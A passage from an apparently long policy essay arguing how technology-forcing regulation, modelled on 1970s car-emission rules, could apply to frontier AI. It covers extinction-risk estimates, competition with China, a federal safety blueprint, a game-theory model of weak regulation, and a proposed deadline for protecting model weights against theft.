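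So the argument for reversing Leventhal's conclusion depends on two estimates that nobody can make well. Russell says that some companies publicly put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that engineers at leading developers have told him 60% or 70%. He concludes that the industry misses the nuclear limit by "a factor of 10 to 50 million". The figures that Mint reports give a factor of 1 million to 7 million, and the nuclear limit is yearly, while the extinction risk is over an unstated period. The error hardly matters to his argument, because even a 0.1% chance would be 10,000 times the nuclear limit. But the percentages are personal opinions, and others disagree. Sarah Erfani, a professor at the University of Melbourne who spoke on the same panel, doesn't expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", though she wants work on the risks to start now.

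Dean Ball argues in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that governments may have to regulate catastrophic risks deliberately, because markets and lawsuits often handle them badly. But he also fears that a frightening event could make policymakers panic and regulate more strictly than necessary.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the mistake. The EPA's 1973 argument that a suspension is harder to reverse than a strict limit did not persuade Leventhal, but it is stronger for AI models whose weights anyone can download. In Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), Russell says that users could remove such a model's safeguards and that nobody can contain it once it has spread. By contrast, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it ran the model on computers it controlled. A wrong decision to allow the release of a model run this way may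 still be correctable, unless the harm comes before anyone notices.

A carmaker's inability to comply was a good reason for delay in 1973 because a year of extra pollution was tolerable. But a model that is too dangerous to run without a safeguard is just as dangerous when nobody knows how to build the safeguard. In that case, infeasibility justifies relief only if interim measures can reduce the risk.

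### Rivals and the fear of losing the lead

American officials often treat losing to China as the greater danger. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Too little, too late*. On this view, a rule that binds only American companies lets countries without such a rule take the lead. The Chinese reaction to Amodei's proposal somewhat supports that fear. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

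Foreign companies had to meet the 1970 limits on car emissions to sell cars in the United States. A government can likewise keep a foreign AI model out of its market, but that doesn't protect its citizens from an attack by someone who uses the model abroad.

Russell answers that every country is in danger if any company loses control of its AI, so China and the United States have reason to agree on minimum standards. He cites the international ban on CFCs, the coolants that damaged the ozone layer, which also forced companies to develop new technology. But governments could check whether a factory made CFCs far more easily than they can check what a data centre is training.

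Critics also suspect the companies' motives. In Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that companies can slow down without anyone's approval, and that when they appeal to government they are in effect asking for protection from competition. Amodei replies that they need at least a waiver from competition law before they can slow down together. Such a waiver would have to allow agreements to delay models but still forbid agreements to delay safeguards, like the one carmakers allegedly made.

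The fear of losing the lead is a much weaker objection to rules that require developers to guard against theft. A developer that lets a foreign state copy its model's weights gives away its lead at once. Protecting the weights can slow research, but it also protects the lead that Bessent wants to keep.

### Standards that developers don't write

Under ARI's blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), developers would still publish their own safety frameworks, but each framework would have to meet a minimum level of protection set by the federal government. The rules would cover companies that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would apply to models that a company uses internally as well as those it sells.

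ARI proposes that "proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it", so the regulator could demand more than any company has achieved. But ARI doesn't name any missing safeguard or set a date for inventing one, and it wants the minimum to reflect best practices, so a cautious regulator might only require what the best performers already do. ARI also expects the regulator to tighten the rules when a developer demonstrates something better. In Puller's model, that prospect can discourage invention if competition is weak.

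Other parts of the blueprint are stricter than the 1970 law. When the regulator revises the standards, it can change the technical requirements but can't accept a lower margin of safety. If anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should stop work until the dispute is resolved.

For dangers that the standards don't cover, senior officials could order an immediate halt or recall. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These requirements would limit abuse, but officials may struggle to produce such evidence about a kind of disaster that has never happened. The whole scheme would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

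### A model of weak rules

A regulator also has to decide which companies to bind. Some people want rules for those who use AI, and others want rules for those who build the models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes serious objections to both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how a rule aimed at the wrong company can make products less safe.

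In the simplest version of their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. Each can add safety. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. If the developer raises safety to *b*₀ and the specialist raises it further to *b*₁, their profits in the example that Laufer and colleagues use are

developer: *sb*₁ − *b*₀²

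specialist: (1 − *s*)*b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

where *s* is the developer's share of the revenue. With equal shares and no regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety and then stops, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product ends up at 0.5.

If a law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will have to do all the safety work. The specialist barely makes a profit, but that is better than leaving the market.

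| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist reduces safety, by as much as a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives each company part of the revenue, some minimum on the specialist alone reduces safety. A minimum at or above the unregulated level of 0.5 cannot reduce safety.

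In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each gains when the other spends more on safety, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so without a law that makes it binding.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that customers pay for safety, the companies know their costs, and nobody breaks the rules. The model leaves out foreign rivals, harm to strangers, and new inventions that make safety cheaper, so it can't show whether a strict limit would produce a safeguard that doesn't exist yet. It does suggest that a rule on protecting AI models should cover both the developer and other companies that hold copies.

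### A rule for protecting model weights

The theft of model weights is a good test for a technology-forcing rule because testers can attempt it and report what happened. RAND's security levels also provide a target. The highest, SL5, is out of reach for now, so a first rule might aim for SL4.

Suppose Congress requires every covered developer, and every cloud company that stores its weights, to reach that level by 1 January 2030. To pass, a company has to keep its weights safe from a government-approved team of attackers for a year, using whatever defences it chooses. Passing may prove little, because a foreign state might have better methods than the test team. If a company with inadequate defences has a 40% chance of holding off one team, it has only a 6.4% chance of holding off three, assuming the results are independent. Extra teams would add much less if they all used the same methods.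 A dangerous model might also arrive in 2028, before the deadline, so the law would need to bar companies from training or using one until they passed.

An independent body would report every six months on whether the required protection was achievable, as the National Academy of Sciences did for cars. It would need legal power to question developers, chipmakers and security companies. Suppliers that could sell the protection would have a reason to contradict developers who called the standard impossible. The body could still fail because it lacked experts, since many of the best work for the developers or for intelligence agencies that keep their methods secret.

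A developer could get a single one-year suspension if it proved that it had tried in good faith to comply and the independent body agreed that the protection wasn't available. It could keep using its existing models during that year but couldn't train or use more dangerous ones. This restriction follows from the reversed comparison of errors, because the suspension would no longer allow the danger to grow. The suspension is the part of the plan that politics could most easily defeat, as the repeated postponements of the car limits suggest. A president could also claim that national security required an exemption for an entire industry. A late postponement would put any company that had already paid to comply at a disadvantage, as Leventhal feared would happen to Ford.

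Until the deadline, every company would have to match the best protection already in use. Suppose the test team needs 60, 45, 30, 20, 10 and 5 days to steal the weights of six developers. The EPA's formula for small industries averages the best five, which gives 33 days. Because that average includes five of the six developers, the regulator might do better to require the second-best result, 45 days, which two companies have already achieved. But if a foreign state could steal the leader's weights in only 20 days, even the leader would be unprotected. Developers could also keep the minimum low by agreeing not to improve. Publishing the leader's methods would help thieves, so the regulator would have to help other companies catch up confidentially.

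Finally, the regulator would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, without considering feasibility at this step, as Judge Bork required for vinyl chloride. It would have to assess the combined risk from all developers. If each of five developers has a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. To keep the total at 1%, each developer would have to cut its own risk to about 0.2%. If that were impossible, the regulator would have to accept a higher total, allow fewer developers to hold such models, or allow none.

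This last part depends on numbers that nobody can yet estimate with confidence. A regulator under pressure could pick a figure that let every company pass. If a developer abroad published the weights of an equally dangerous model, people who would otherwise have to steal one could download it instead.
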